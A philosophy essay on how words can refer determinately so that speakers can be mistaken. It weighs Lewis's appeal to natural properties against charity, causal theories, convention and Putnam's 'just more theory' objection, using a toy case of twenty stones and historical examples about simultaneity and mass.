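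People also make errors that hardly anyone else would make. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, dealt with these by comparing an individual to others of the same kind. He used the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17. If one calculator has a manufacturing defect that gives this state unusual causes and effects, the state still counts as storing that number, because it does so in calculators of that model generally. Similarly, if other speakers use "gold" only for gold, a lone speaker who applies it to pyrite may be wrong, however regularly they do so.

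The comparison needs a suitable group of speakers. If the group contained only people who call stone 10 "gold", the speaker would be right again. Lewis acknowledged that it may be unclear how broad a kind to use, and said that meaning is then somewhat indeterminate. An interpreter can reject a group chosen just to make one speaker right, but only by treating some classes of people as better than others for this purpose. The comparison also cannot show that an entire community has made the same mistake.

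### Counting what the speaker knows

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argued that interpreters should maximise knowledge rather than true belief. He imagined a man who wrongly believes that he can tell a stranger's character and history from her face. The man looks at a woman and forms opinions that are all false of her but happen to be true of another woman he has never met. An interpreter who maximised true belief would have reason to take his opinions to be about the absent woman. But he knows nothing about her, whereas he knows a few things about the woman he is looking at, such as that she is standing in front of him. An interpreter who maximised knowledge would therefore correctly take his opinions to be about the woman in front of him, and count his opinions about her character as false.

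This principle removes the advantage that "gold or stone 10" had under charity. Suppose the speaker is an experienced prospector who can usually tell gold from pyrite but has misjudged stone 10 in poor light. The assertion about stone 10 is true on the gerrymandered reading, but only by luck, because the prospector judged it by colour and would have said the same about any similar lump of pyrite.

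| Reading of the prospector's word "gold" | True assertions | Assertions that express knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| gold | 19 | 19 |
| shiny and yellow | 19 | 19 |
| gold or stone 10 | 20 | 19 |

The result is a three-way tie, so the interpreter has to consider what else the prospector knows. People who test a few pieces of gold can come to know that gold in general conducts electricity. Testing the same pieces does not let them know that everything that is gold or stone 10 conducts electricity, since stone 10 is made of something else. "Gold" therefore gives the prospector more general knowledge than the gerrymandered reading does. This seems to me the best argument for knowledge maximisation here, but it depends on distinguishing properties that support generalisation from those that do not, which is very nearly the distinction between natural and unnatural properties. A follower of Williamson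 could reply that knowledge explains why natural properties matter to interpretation, so naturalness need not be a separate constraint, but that explanation would still use the distinction.

For similar reasons, maximising knowledge resists the constructions that make a whole theory true better than charity does. Reinterpreting "governs" so that it relates Mars to Ada makes the astrologer's claim true, but doesn't make it knowledge. However, the astrologer doesn't know the claim on the ordinary reading either. When a speaker has no knowledge on either reading, an interpreter has to look at other uses of the word to choose between the readings.

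### What causes people to use a word

Causal theories start with the connection between words and things. In the version associated with Saul Kripke and Putnam's earlier work, people first apply "gold" to some samples, and later speakers pick up the word from them. The word then stands for whatever is of the same kind as the samples. This allows for far more error than charity does. A whole community could call pyrite "gold" for centuries and be wrong, as long as the original samples were gold.

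But the samples have many things in common. If they are stones 1 to 5, they are all gold, all shiny and yellow, and all members of the class of things that are gold or stone 10. Pointing at or handling the stones connects the speaker to them but does not determine which of these classes the word stands for. The theory gives the right answer because it adds "of the same kind", and "gold or stone 10" is not a kind in the intended sense. This addition openly appeals to something like naturalness.

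A simpler causal theory, which doesn't use samples, says that a word stands for whatever causes people to use it. Jerry Fodor showed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) why this leaves no room for error. Gold causes the speaker to say "gold", but so does convincing pyrite. On this theory, the word therefore stands for gold or convincing pyrite, and the speaker is right about stone 10. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each apparent mistake adds another "or" to the word's meaning. There are four well-known ways to solve it.

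Fred Dretske suggested in 1981 that a word's meaning depends on what causes its use while someone is learning it. If a child's teachers show her only gold, "gold" means gold, and she is wrong if she later calls pyrite "gold". Fodor objected that she would also have called convincing pyrite "gold" if a teacher had shown her some during the lessons. The lessons therefore connected the word with gold or convincing pyrite, although no pyrite was present.

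Other philosophers tried to make room for error by counting only what causes people to use a word when conditions are good. Pyrite that looks like gold makes people say "gold" in poor light, but not in a laboratory. But which conditions are good depends on what the word means. A laboratory is a good place to find out whether a stone is gold, while daylight is enough to see whether it is shiny and yellow. An interpreter who does not yet know what "gold" means therefore cannot tell which conditions are good.

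Ruth Millikan and others tried to explain error by biological or social function. They held that people have kept using "gold" because it helped them when they applied it to gold, for example by letting them trade in a metal that does not tarnish. When someone calls pyrite "gold", the word fails to serve that function. But each time the word helped someone and the object was gold, the object was also gold or stone 10. To say that the word helped because the object was gold, and not because it was gold or stone 10, an interpreter has to treat some properties as better explanations than others.

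Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Pyrite makes people say "gold" only because gold does. If gold stopped prompting the word, pyrite would stop too, but if people learned to recognise pyrite and stopped calling it "gold", gold would still prompt the word. So the word means gold, and its use for pyrite is an error. This handles stone 10 well but has more trouble with "shiny and yellow". For someone who judges by appearance, gold prompts the word only by being shiny and yellow, so gold's link to the word depends on the link from that appearance, which is the reverse of what Fodor needs. He could answer that competent speakers are ready to use many other signs of gold, including other people's opinions. His theory also describes the connections as laws that link properties to uses of words, and few people would expect a law to include the property of being gold or stone 10.

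Lewis agreed that causes often matter to reference, but he preferred to include them in the descriptions that speakers associate with a word, a view he called causal descriptivism. For instance, "beech tree" may refer to beeches partly because a speaker believes that beeches are, in a certain way, the source of the speaker's uses of the term. Lewis's reason was that causal theories do not always work. Sometimes an old-fashioned description gives a better answer, and sometimes the two conflict, so a mixture of causal and other descriptions can cover more cases. But once the causal connection is only part of what speakers believe, an interpreter who may assign any meaning to "source" can make that belief true too. Causal descriptivism therefore needs a further constraint.

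Another reason to look beyond causation is that, on Lewis's account of it, a causal theory of reference would still rely on natural properties, though less directly. For Lewis, causation depends on what would have happened otherwise, which depends in turn on the laws of nature. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, laws are regularities that belong to the best overall description of the world, the one that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Without a restriction on vocabulary, someone could invent a predicate *F* that applies to everything in exactly those possible worlds where a given description is true. "Everything is *F*" would then be as simple as a description could be, and as informative as the original. Lewis prevented this by requiring the basic vocabulary to stand for natural properties. Philosophers who take causation to be basic can reject this reason.

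### Conventions of truthfulness

Lewis had a positive account of how a community's practices give sentences their truth conditions, which he illustrated with "Ionlay!", a sentence that is true if a lion is present. Karl, a member of the community, wants to say it only if a lion is present, and believes the people he talks to want the same. When he hears it, he comes to believe that a lion is present, and he believes they react the same way. He also thinks they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect otherwise. If people in the community generally have such attitudes, they share what Lewis called a convention of truthfulness, and the sentence means that a lion is present.

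The convention connects what people say with what they believe, and does not require the beliefs to be true. A speaker who mistakes a large dog for a lion and shouts "Ionlay!" follows the convention but says something false. Likewise, a speaker who believes that stone 10 is gold can say so truthfully, in this sense, and still be wrong. The account therefore explains false belief directly. It also explains slips, in which people say something that does not match their beliefs.

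Convention can also explain the misuse of words. Bennett gives the example of someone who says "N is a conniving swine" to mean that N is a schemer. The hearer has always used "connive" in its older sense of pretending not to notice, but works out what the speaker means. Davidson took such improvisation as evidence that communication does not need conventions. Bennett disagreed because the speaker wrongly expected the hearer to use the word in the same way, and the hearer succeeded by spotting the mistake. In a convention, by contrast, everyone relies on true beliefs about how others understand a word. The case shows that people can communicate on a particular occasion without following a convention, and also that having a convention makes it possible to identify a departure from it.

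Convention covers the widest range of errors of these proposals, but it assumes that the interpreter already knows what people believe. If speakers try to say "that is gold" only when they believe that something is gold, the sentence means that it is gold. If they try to say it only when they believe that something is gold or stone 10, the sentence means that it is gold or stone 10. The convention has the same form in both cases. Lewis proposed to settle beliefs and desires first, using charity and the requirement that they make sense of behaviour, and then derive the meanings of sentences from them. A decade later, he still thought it better to begin with beliefs, but admitted that this would relocate Putnam's problem rather than avoid it.

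Lewis also wanted truth conditions to follow from finite rules that are preferably "reasonably uniform and simple", so simplicity raises the same difficulty about vocabulary as it did for Davidson. Lewis was confident that some solution existed. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect interpretations that disagreed about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing.

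### The best case for charity

Jackman gives the strongest argument that charity is enough, using a revised version of the principle. On this version, the right interpretation is the one that makes the greatest weight of the speaker's commitments true. These commitments include unspoken assumptions and anything the speaker would assent to if asked. One commitment has more weight than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them is false.

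Jackman's example is someone who feels water dripping from an air conditioner and says "It is raining". Letting "rain" apply to the drips would make this remark true, but would conflict with the speaker's much deeper commitments, such as that rain does not come from air conditioners. So the remark is false. The same approach can include what is right in causal theories and in appeals to the community, because we are also strongly committed to taking our memories to be about whatever caused them and to accepting correction from other speakers. That is why Burge's patient can still mean arthritis by "arthritis". His one mistaken belief, that he has arthritis in his thigh, counts for less than everything that commits him to using the word as his doctors do.

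The approach works well on stone 10. Besides "stone 10 is gold", the speaker is committed to "pyrite is not gold", "a stone can look like gold without being gold" and "a chemist can tell whether something is gold". Shown the result of a chemical test, most people would give up "stone 10 is gold" and keep the rest. An interpreter who takes "gold" to mean gold therefore treats one weakly held commitment as false so that several firmly held ones are true, without ranking any properties by naturalness.

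But this calculation holds the meanings of the other words fixed, and Jackman insists that charity applies to the whole vocabulary at once. Suppose "pyrite" stands for all pyrite except stone 10, and we adjust the meaning of "chemist can tell" to match. Then all the commitments are true together, and the weights make no difference because they matter only when commitments conflict. If words may stand for any set at all, a consistent set of commitments need never conflict. Jackman says that two commitments conflict when no "available" semantic value would make both true, but does not say which values are available. If every set is available, the interpreter can again make all the commitments true, which leaves no error. If only some are, charity is subject to a further constraint of just the sort that Lewis was looking for.

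Jackman's definition of a commitment suggests a better reply. If the speaker's commitments include what they would say after seeing the test result, then "stone 10 is not gold" is one of them. It contradicts "stone 10 is gold" on any reading that keeps the words' extensions constant, so at least one must be false, and the later verdict carries more weight. The interpreter can therefore say that the speaker is wrong without ranking properties by naturalness. But the interpreter must decide which hypothetical changes of mind to count, since a forged certificate might also persuade the speaker. The speaker would reject the certificate on discovering the forgery, but the interpreter has to interpret that reaction as well.

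The method can also detect only errors that the speaker would eventually give up. A speaker might go on calling stone 10 "gold" whatever the chemist reports, and adjust every other opinion to fit. On Jackman's account, the interpreter then has no conflicting verdict to work with, and the speaker's stubbornness makes the gerrymandered reading fit better. Lewis's proposal allows the interpreter to say that this speaker is wrong too, because stone 10 differs from the nine lumps of gold whether or not the speaker admits it.

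## How does restricting words to natural referents make error possible?

Lewis limited what words can stand for so that speakers could be wrong. He first used a strict rule about which sets could be extensions, then replaced it with a balance between naturalness and fit. This balance gives a condition for saying that someone is mistaken.

### A strict rule about extensions

Merrill, who was not a realist himself, proposed the idea in 1980 as the answer that a realist should give to Putnam. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis set it out for a simple language whose logical words already have their meanings and whose other words are all predicates. Suppose that every property is either natural or not, with nothing in between. A set of things is eligible to be the extension of a predicate only if its members are exactly the things in the domain that share some natural property. The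 same rule applies to relations, with sets of pairs in place of sets of things. An interpretation is eligible if all the extensions it assigns are eligible, and it is correct if it also makes the ideal theory true.

Suppose the only natural properties among the twenty stones are being gold, being pyrite and being granite. Only three of the 1,048,576 sets of stones are then eligible extensions for the speaker's word "gold". Of the speaker's assertions, 19 are true if the word stands for gold, 10 if it stands for pyrite, and one if it stands for granite. The set of stones 1 to 10 is not eligible, so no eligible interpretation makes the speaker right about everything.

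By Lewis's definition, a theory that is false on every eligible interpretation has no correct interpretation, so the definition does not pick out a particular false sentence. To conclude that the speaker is wrong about stone 10, the interpreter also needs the rule that let "Jack the Ripper" name whoever came closest to fitting the detective's description. The eligible interpretation that comes closest to making the speaker right is the one on which "gold" means gold, and on that interpretation the speaker's only false assertion is "Stone 10 is gold".

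The strict rule does not expose every mistake, as the astrologer's theory shows. The world contains only Mars, placid Ada and hot-tempered Ben, and the names keep their ordinary bearers. Suppose the eligible properties are being a planet, being a person, being hot-tempered, being placid and having mass. The only eligible relation is gravitational attraction, which holds between any two different things, so "governs" can no longer stand for the single pair of Mars and Ada. But all three of the astrologer's sentences are still true if "governs" stands for attraction and "hot-tempered" stands for being a person. Mars attracts Ada, Ada is a person, and in this world a thing is a person if and only if a planet attracts it.

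The astrologer avoids error here only by saying so little. Suppose the theory also includes the sentence "Ben is not hot-tempered". An interpreter with unlimited freedom can still make all four sentences true by applying "hot-tempered" to Ada alone and letting "governs" relate only Mars to Ada. Under the restriction, no interpretation makes them all true. For "Ben is not hot-tempered" to be true, nothing that "planet" applies to can attract Ben, so "planet" must apply to Ben alone. "Hot-tempered" must then apply to exactly the things that Ben attracts, which are Mars and Ada, but no eligible property belongs to both of them and not to Ben.

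Lewis claimed only that the restriction removes the guarantee that a consistent theory will be true. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, faults the approach for giving sensible results only for expressively rich languages. The astrologer's three sentences illustrate the problem. A few isolated assertions may therefore not be enough to show that a speaker is wrong, however strictly the interpreter limits the candidate referents.

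### Weighing naturalness against fit

Lewis did not keep the strict rule because he could find no good place to draw the line between eligible and ineligible properties. If only perfectly natural properties were eligible, no word could stand for cats or pencils. If every property with a finite definition in perfectly natural terms were eligible, too many would qualify. "Gold or stone 10" probably would, since a long enough physical description could single out stone 10.

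Lewis therefore made eligibility a matter of degree and weighed it against fit. The correct interpretation best balances assigning natural referents with making the speakers' total theory true. A word can still have an unnatural referent if that referent fits people's use of the word well enough. "Grue" stands for grue things, because its definition leaves no better candidate. Lewis also described an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and pointed out that he had just referred to it.

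The balance also explains why people had words for sticks and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Reading "star" as a word for some property of quarks would give the word a more natural referent but make nearly everything people say about stars false.

Names work similarly, because some things are better candidates for what a name refers to than others. Lewis's example is a cat called Bruce and a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the better candidate because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundary but not at the chunk's. By the same reasoning, "stone 10" names a stone rather than the stone together with some of the air above it.

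Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, argues that Lewis's preference for natural referents is the ordinary preference for simple theories, applied to theories of meaning, rather than a rule he invented to get the answers he wanted. Williams traces it to Lewis's 1975 view that the right account of what the words in a sentence mean is the best one by our usual standards for judging such accounts. Lewis worried that this made word meaning no more objective than the standards. Simplicity is one of them, and his 1983 restriction on the vocabulary for stating laws of nature gave him an objective way to measure it. An account of what words stand for is simple if it assigns them referents with short definitions in that vocabulary, and those are the natural referents.

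Williams also suggests how to calculate the balance. The interpreter measures the length of each referent's definition in perfectly natural terms, then adds up the lengths for the whole vocabulary. As a toy measure of length, Williams counts connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural properties, then having both is one step less natural, because its definition needs one "and".

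Let *F* be the number of a speaker's assertions that are false under an interpretation, and let *C* be the total number of connectives in the definitions of the extensions it assigns. The weight *w* is the number of false assertions that the interpreter will accept to avoid one connective. The interpretation's score is then

*F* + *w* × *C*

and the lowest score wins. Suppose interpretation N is more natural than interpretation M, but M fits better. N wins if

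*F*(N) + *w* × *C*(N) < *F*(M) + *w* × *C*(M),

which is the same as

*F*(N) − *F*(M) < *w* × [*C*(M) − *C*(N)].

The left-hand side is the fit that the interpreter loses by choosing N. The right-hand side is the naturalness gained, which the weight converts into units of false assertions. An interpreter may therefore attribute additional errors to a speaker only if the gain in naturalness outweighs the loss of fit. The interpreter may call a particular assertion false only if, among all the candidates, the best interpretation that makes it false scores lower than the best one that makes it true.

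### Scoring the stones

Full definitions in the language of physics would be too long to write out, so the table treats "gold", "shiny", "yellow", "is stone 10" and "is stone 11" as basic. It gives each reading's score in general and at two sample weights.

| Reading of the speaker's word "gold" | False verdicts | Connectives | Score | Score if *w* = ½ | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
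| gold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shiny and yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 + *w* | 1½ | 3 |
| gold or stone 10 | 0 | 1 | *w* | ½ | 2 |
| shiny and yellow and not stone 11 | 0 | 3 | 3*w* | 1½ | 6 |

If the weight is below 1, "gold or stone 10" wins and the speaker has made no mistake. If it is above 1, "gold" wins and the speaker is wrong about stone 10. At exactly 1 the two readings tie, and "Stone 10 is gold" is true on one and false on the other. "Gold" and "shiny and yellow" fit equally well, so any weight above zero favours "gold". Lewis gave no figure for the weight. He called the terms of trade "vague" and accepted that reference would be moderately indeterminate as a result.

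The threshold is 1 only because "is stone 10" was treated as basic. Defining it in physical terms would take many more connectives. If "gold or stone 10" then had 50 connectives in all, it would score 50*w*, and any weight above 1/50 would make the speaker wrong. The harder an exception is to describe in natural terms, the less weight an interpreter has to give naturalness in order to reject it.

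The scores also depend on which words the toy vocabulary counts as basic. If the first eleven stones are the only yellow ones, "yellow" ties with "gold", because it gives one false verdict and needs no connectives. They tie only because the table counts "yellow" as basic. An interpreter who counted "gold or stone 10" as basic could give that reading a perfect score of 0. The scores are therefore no use for choosing a reading until something fixes the basic vocabulary, and for Lewis the perfectly natural properties fix it. "Yellow" has a longer definition than "gold" in terms of those properties, so the two no longer tie.

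The winning reading also determines whether the word applies to stones the speaker has not yet seen, which fit alone could not do. If "gold" means gold, a chemical test of stone 21 settles whether the word applies to it, and the speaker can be wrong about it.

The toy rule readily attributes scattered errors, but it tends to treat a regular error as a different meaning. Suppose another speaker calls several lumps of pyrite "gold" and never says of any pyrite that it is not gold. Reading the word as "gold" then adds one penalty point for each lump, while reading it as "gold or pyrite" adds only the penalty for a single connective, however many lumps there are. At a weight of 3, a speaker who has called two lumps of pyrite "gold" is wrong twice, since 2 is less than 3. A speaker who has done this with five lumps is right every time, because the word now stands for gold or pyrite. If the five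 stones had nothing natural in common, each would need its own exception, for a total penalty of 15, and the speaker would be wrong five times.

That result may seem too generous to someone who keeps mistaking pyrite for gold, and it depends on counting only verdicts about single stones. Suppose the same speaker also says that all gold is soft enough to mark with a knife, and makes two more general claims that are true of gold but not of pyrite. Interpreting the word as "gold or pyrite" now makes three assertions false and scores 6, while "gold" still scores 5. "Gold" is therefore the better interpretation, and the speaker is wrong about the five lumps.

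Lewis measured fit by how much of a speaker's theory is true, and a theory contains each sentence only once, however often the speaker utters it. If the interpreter counted utterances instead, a person could make "Stone 10 is gold" true by repeating it often enough.

A statistician might replace the count of false verdicts with probabilities of error. Historians face the same trade-off when they read obsolete science. Williams (2010) finds in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* that we often take earlier scientists to have held false beliefs about an interesting kind of thing rather than true beliefs about an uninteresting one.

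### A limit that speakers do not set

The score does not require the speaker to care about natural properties or to have heard of them. The speaker with the twenty stones, for example, need not know what a proton is. Causal theorists look for the missing constraint in the connection between speaker and thing, and intention theorists look for it in the speaker. Lewis, who remarked that "it takes two to make a reference", placed it in the thing.

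Lewis argued that the constraint restricting words to natural referents cannot come from speakers' decisions. Suppose words stood for natural things only because speakers had decided that they should. To decide this, speakers would have to say or think something such as "Our words shall stand for natural things". But that sentence needs an interpretation too, and until the constraint applies, an interpreter can give "natural" any extension at all. The decision therefore cannot create the constraint, because it has no definite content unless the constraint already applies. Lewis took the main lesson of Putnam's argument to be that what people say and think does not settle what they refer to, or even how reference is to be settled.

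Speakers still have a good deal of influence over what their words refer to, since fit depends on what they say. Someone who wanted a word that covers both gold and stone 10 could coin "golt", define it that way, and apply it to stone 10 while agreeing that the stone is pyrite. Reading "golt" as gold would then make the definition false, along with much else the speaker says. Unless a speaker does something like this, the word refers by default to the more natural candidate.

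Schwarz doubts that Lewis accepted any of this as a direct account of how words refer. On Schwarz's interpretation, Lewis adopted Putnam's picture of language for the sake of argument and offered the best reply available within it. He still held his own account, based on conventions, which rest on what people believe and expect. Naturalness would then affect words only indirectly, by limiting what beliefs people can have. Schwarz admits that a footnote in Lewis's later paper *Many, but Almost One* counts against this interpretation, since Lewis wrote there that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought". Both interpretations allow for error about stone 10, but if Schwarz is right, the interpreter has to look for it first in the speaker's beliefs.

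Because naturalness does not depend on speakers, even Putnam's ideal theory can be false. Suppose that stone 10 is a counterfeit rather than pyrite, and that no test humans could ever carry out would distinguish it from gold. "Stone 10 is gold" would then belong to the ideal theory, and Putnam's construction would make the sentence true by including the counterfeit in the extension of "gold". But the counterfeit differs from gold in its nature, so an extension that includes it is less natural than one that includes only gold. If naturalness has enough weight, "gold" refers to gold alone, and the ideal theory contains a false sentence that nobody will ever have a reason to give up.

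### Is the constraint just more theory?

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam discussed the suggestion that causal chains connect words to things. He argued that even a correct account of such chains would not solve the problem, because the word "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does. His reply applies to any proposed constraint on reference. The words that state the constraint become part of the total theory, and an interpreter can make the enlarged theory true just as easily as before.

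Suppose the speaker with the twenty stones adds a twenty-first sentence: "The things I call 'gold' share a natural property." The interpreter can keep stones 1 to 10 as the extension of "gold" and take "natural property" to apply to membership of that set. All twenty-one sentences are then true. If the speaker explains what "natural" means, the interpreter can reinterpret the explanation too. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" objection, because it treats the proposed constraint as more sentences to be interpreted.

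Lewis replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the constraint. The constraint requires an interpretation to assign natural extensions, not to make a sentence about naturalness true. Stones 1 to 10 do not share a natural property, and reinterpreting the speaker's word "natural" does not make them more alike.

In the toy score, the extra, twenty-first sentence even counts against the gerrymandered reading. The interpreter works out *C* from the extensions themselves, not from what the speaker says about them. On the gerrymandered reading, the extra sentence is true only if the interpreter also gives "natural property" a peculiar extension, which adds at least one more connective. If "gold" means gold, the sentence is true with "natural property" meaning natural property.

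Michael Devitt had made the same reply in 1983, on behalf of a causal theory, and Lewis credited him with it. Devitt held that causal relations explain why "cat" refers to cats. He gave the same kind of answer to the question of why "cause" refers to causation, and to each further question. *On Determining Reference* (Devitt 1997) points out that Putnam had described this position accurately when he wrote that for the realist "reference is fixed by causation itself". Putnam nevertheless rejected the reply as begging the question, and Ernest Sosa called the result an impasse. Devitt disagreed, arguing that Putnam had only repeated the original objection instead of answering the reply.

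Lewis explained why the dispute can look like a stalemate. A challenger asks how words can have determinate reference, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words of that description got their reference. Repeating the first answer begs the question, and if the respondent gives a different one, the challenger can ask the same thing about its words. The respondent can never win under these rules, but the description may still be correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint they describe.

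Putnam also applied the objection selectively. He allowed that people could fix what their words stand for if they had a mysterious power to grasp things directly with the mind, though he thought believing in such a power was bad science. Lewis asked why grasping a cat with the mind should fix reference any better than holding one in one's hands. "Grasps" is a word too, and an interpreter could reinterpret it as easily as "causes". If the objection works against natural constraints, it ought to work against supernatural ones too, and Putnam gave no reason for treating them differently.

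Lewis's distinction between satisfying a statement and obeying a constraint seems right, and it is enough to defeat Putnam's argument that no constraint on reference is possible. But it does not show that naturalness is the constraint. The same reply could defend causation, knowledge, or a rule that favoured referents beginning with the letter G. Devitt came to see a similar gap in his own version of the reply. An invented relation, reference*, might link the name of Devitt's late cat Nana to a neighbour's dog called Fido, and "cat" to dogs. Someone could describe a causal* relation that produces reference*, just as causal relations produce reference. Reference and reference* obviously differ, but a defender of reference still has to say why the difference matters.

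Devitt answered by appealing to what reference explains. A woman sees Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes her. The fact that her thought refers to cats helps to explain both how Nana's presence caused it and why she stroked Nana, whereas the fact that it refers* to dogs explains neither.

A defender of naturalness needs a similar answer, because an interpreter can invent naturalness*, a ranking that puts "gold or stone 10" at the top. Lewis argues for the ordinary ranking on the grounds that natural properties also account for how things resemble one another and appear in the laws of nature. For example, a stone's being gold helps explain why a knife marks it and why it does not tarnish, but its being gold or stone 10 explains neither. Putnam objected that such a ranking conflicts with physicalism, the view that the world is fundamentally physical. Lewis replied that physicalism supports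 the ranking, because physicalists take physics at face value and physicists claim to discover which properties are most natural.

This gives naturalness a much better claim than naturalness*, but it does not fully explain why a property's role in physics should affect what people mean. Williams describes a blunt response, which is to judge a theory of reference mainly by its results. If the theory assigns the right referents in case after case, and does better than its competitors, then the fact that words tend to refer to natural things is a discovery and needs no deeper explanation. An interpreter can use a theory defended this way, but the case for naturalness is then only as strong as the theory's results, and some of those depend on prior judgements about who is mistaken.

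### Van Fraassen's dissent

Van Fraassen thinks the dispute starts from Lewis's question of how an entire language came to refer to anything, and that nobody needs to answer it. He replies that a good account of how languages grow would apply to every stage, including the earliest. If each stage arose properly from the one before, global descriptivism and natural classes have nothing left to explain. How people acquire and share new words is a question for scientists.

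Van Fraassen thinks speakers cannot coherently worry that their own words have the wrong extensions. An English speaker who feared this about "green" would have to fear that some green things are not in the extension of "green", which nobody who uses the word can sensibly assert. Van Fraassen calls a sentence such as "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English might have developed so that "cat" denoted rats, but people who count "cat" among their own words cannot coherently deny it.

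Lewis and van Fraassen agree that an ideal theory might be false, but disagree about whether this requires any metaphysics. Van Fraassen's position is attractive for one's own language, because an English speaker can call the perfect counterfeit "not gold" without settling what makes "gold" refer to gold.

The speaker with the stones presents a different problem because the interpreter has to understand someone else. Van Fraassen describes a Dutch speaker, Piet, who wonders whether the English word "cat" is a word for what he calls "katten". This is a real question, and Piet can answer it only empirically. He might note what English speakers point at and what they deny. But as with the stones, a record of their verdicts fits many extensions equally well. Van Fraassen accepts that no amount of such evidence would single out one translation.

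In practice, Piet would translate "cat" with a word he already has, and an English-speaking interpreter would do the same with "gold". The interpreter can then test stone 10 and say that the speaker is wrong, but this verdict depends on the translation. An interpreter whose language had a short word for "gold or stone 10" could translate "gold" with that word and conclude that the speaker was right. Lewis can say that this translation is worse, because the nine lumps of gold resemble one another in a way that stone 10 does not resemble them. Van Fraassen declines to rank classes in this way, so he would have to use the evidence to show what is wrong with the translation.

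## Were earlier speakers wrong, or talking about something else?

When two people disagree, an interpreter can say that one of them is wrong, or that they use a word differently and may both be right. A chemist can help with stone 10, because the speaker can look at the test result and take the assertion back. An interpreter has much less to go on when the parties lived centuries apart, or when they agree about every observation and still disagree.

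Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, used Lewis's balance of naturalness and fit to sort such cases. Each person's word stands for whatever property best combines naturalness with that person's own usage. If the same property comes out best for two people, they mean the same thing and disagree about the facts; otherwise they disagree only about meaning. In an example Weatherson borrows from Robert Cummins, a child who says "It isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys" would make listeners suspect the child's politics, whereas "It is fair that dreams are purple" would make them suspect that the child had not learned the word. Highly natural properties are scarce, so a person's usage has to change a good deal before a different one comes out best. On this view, small disagreements are usually about facts.

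### Simultaneity before Einstein

Physicists before 1905 assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever measures them. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, whether they are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, or frame of reference. The difference is small at ordinary speeds. Suppose two flashes 300,000 kilometres apart are simultaneous in one frame. An observer moving along the line between them at 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, will find them a ten-thousandth of a second apart.

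Williams holds that earlier physicists were talking about simultaneity all along and falsely believed that it is not relative. The alternative is that their claim was true of whatever they then meant, and that Einstein changed the subject. Williams admits that some "devious interpretation" would make much more of the old theory true. One such reading takes "simultaneous" to mean simultaneous in the frame in which Greenwich was at rest at noon on 1 January 1700. That relation is the same for everyone, so "whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer" is true on this reading.

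This reading is less natural, because the laws of physics are the same in that frame as in any other, and defining it requires a place and a date. It also attributes some new errors to speakers. By July the Earth's motion round the Sun had carried Greenwich into a different frame, so astronomers there would already have been slightly wrong about which distant events were simultaneous.

Williams adds that it would be "sad" to regard our past selves as speaking truly about something uninteresting. That explains why people prefer to say that our past selves were wrong, but it is poor evidence that they were. The dispute between Einstein and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz is better evidence. As the philosopher Hartry Field points out in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, both men thought that no experiment could reveal whether distant events were absolutely simultaneous.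 Lorentz still believed there was a fact about it, and Einstein did not. Nearly everyone has taken this to be a real disagreement, and in 1987 the physicist John Bell tentatively proposed reviving Lorentz's theory to make better sense of quantum mechanics. If the two men had merely used "simultaneous" for different relations, Bell would only have been proposing to revive a way of talking.

### One word for two masses

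Mass is a harder case, because relativity has two good candidates for what Newtonian physicists meant by "mass". A body's rest mass is the same however fast it moves, while its relativistic mass (its momentum divided by its velocity) grows with speed. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass. Newtonian physicists did not distinguish the two, and each makes a different part of their theory true.

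| What Newtonian physicists held | If "mass" stands for rest mass | If "mass" stands for relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | true | false |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | false | true |
| The force on a body is its mass times its acceleration | false | false |

Weatherson remarks that both candidates are quite natural and seem equally so, which leaves nothing to break the tie between them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field had argued in 1973 that the Newtonian word did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both.

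Field's later paper applies the same idea to an earlier period. Before Newton, people used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight, since the two correlate almost perfectly on the Earth's surface. Suppose a rock on the Moon has more mass than a rock on Earth but weighs less. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the old sense. It would definitely be heavier if it had both more mass and more weight. He adds that our own words may be indeterminate in the same way, because future physicists may find distinctions that we miss.

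An interpreter can find Newtonian physicists mistaken even if nothing settles whether they meant rest mass or relativistic mass by "mass". "Mass is the same at every speed" is true only of rest mass, and "momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass. Anyone who asserted both was therefore wrong on either reading, though the interpreter cannot say which sentence was false.

Later physics may favour one candidate. Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del “masa relativística”*, observes that physicists seem to have replaced relativistic mass with rest mass, the notion closer to Newton's. If rest mass is the more natural quantity, the Newtonian mistake was about momentum. But today's physicists would then be choosing which of Newton's beliefs fixed what he was talking about. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference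 Potential*, calls this a retrospection problem, because the people who held the beliefs made no such choice. Lewis could reply that speakers never had to choose, since naturalness does not depend on them. Even so, a change in physicists' preferred vocabulary is weak evidence about naturalness if both quantities can still be defined equally well in the theory.

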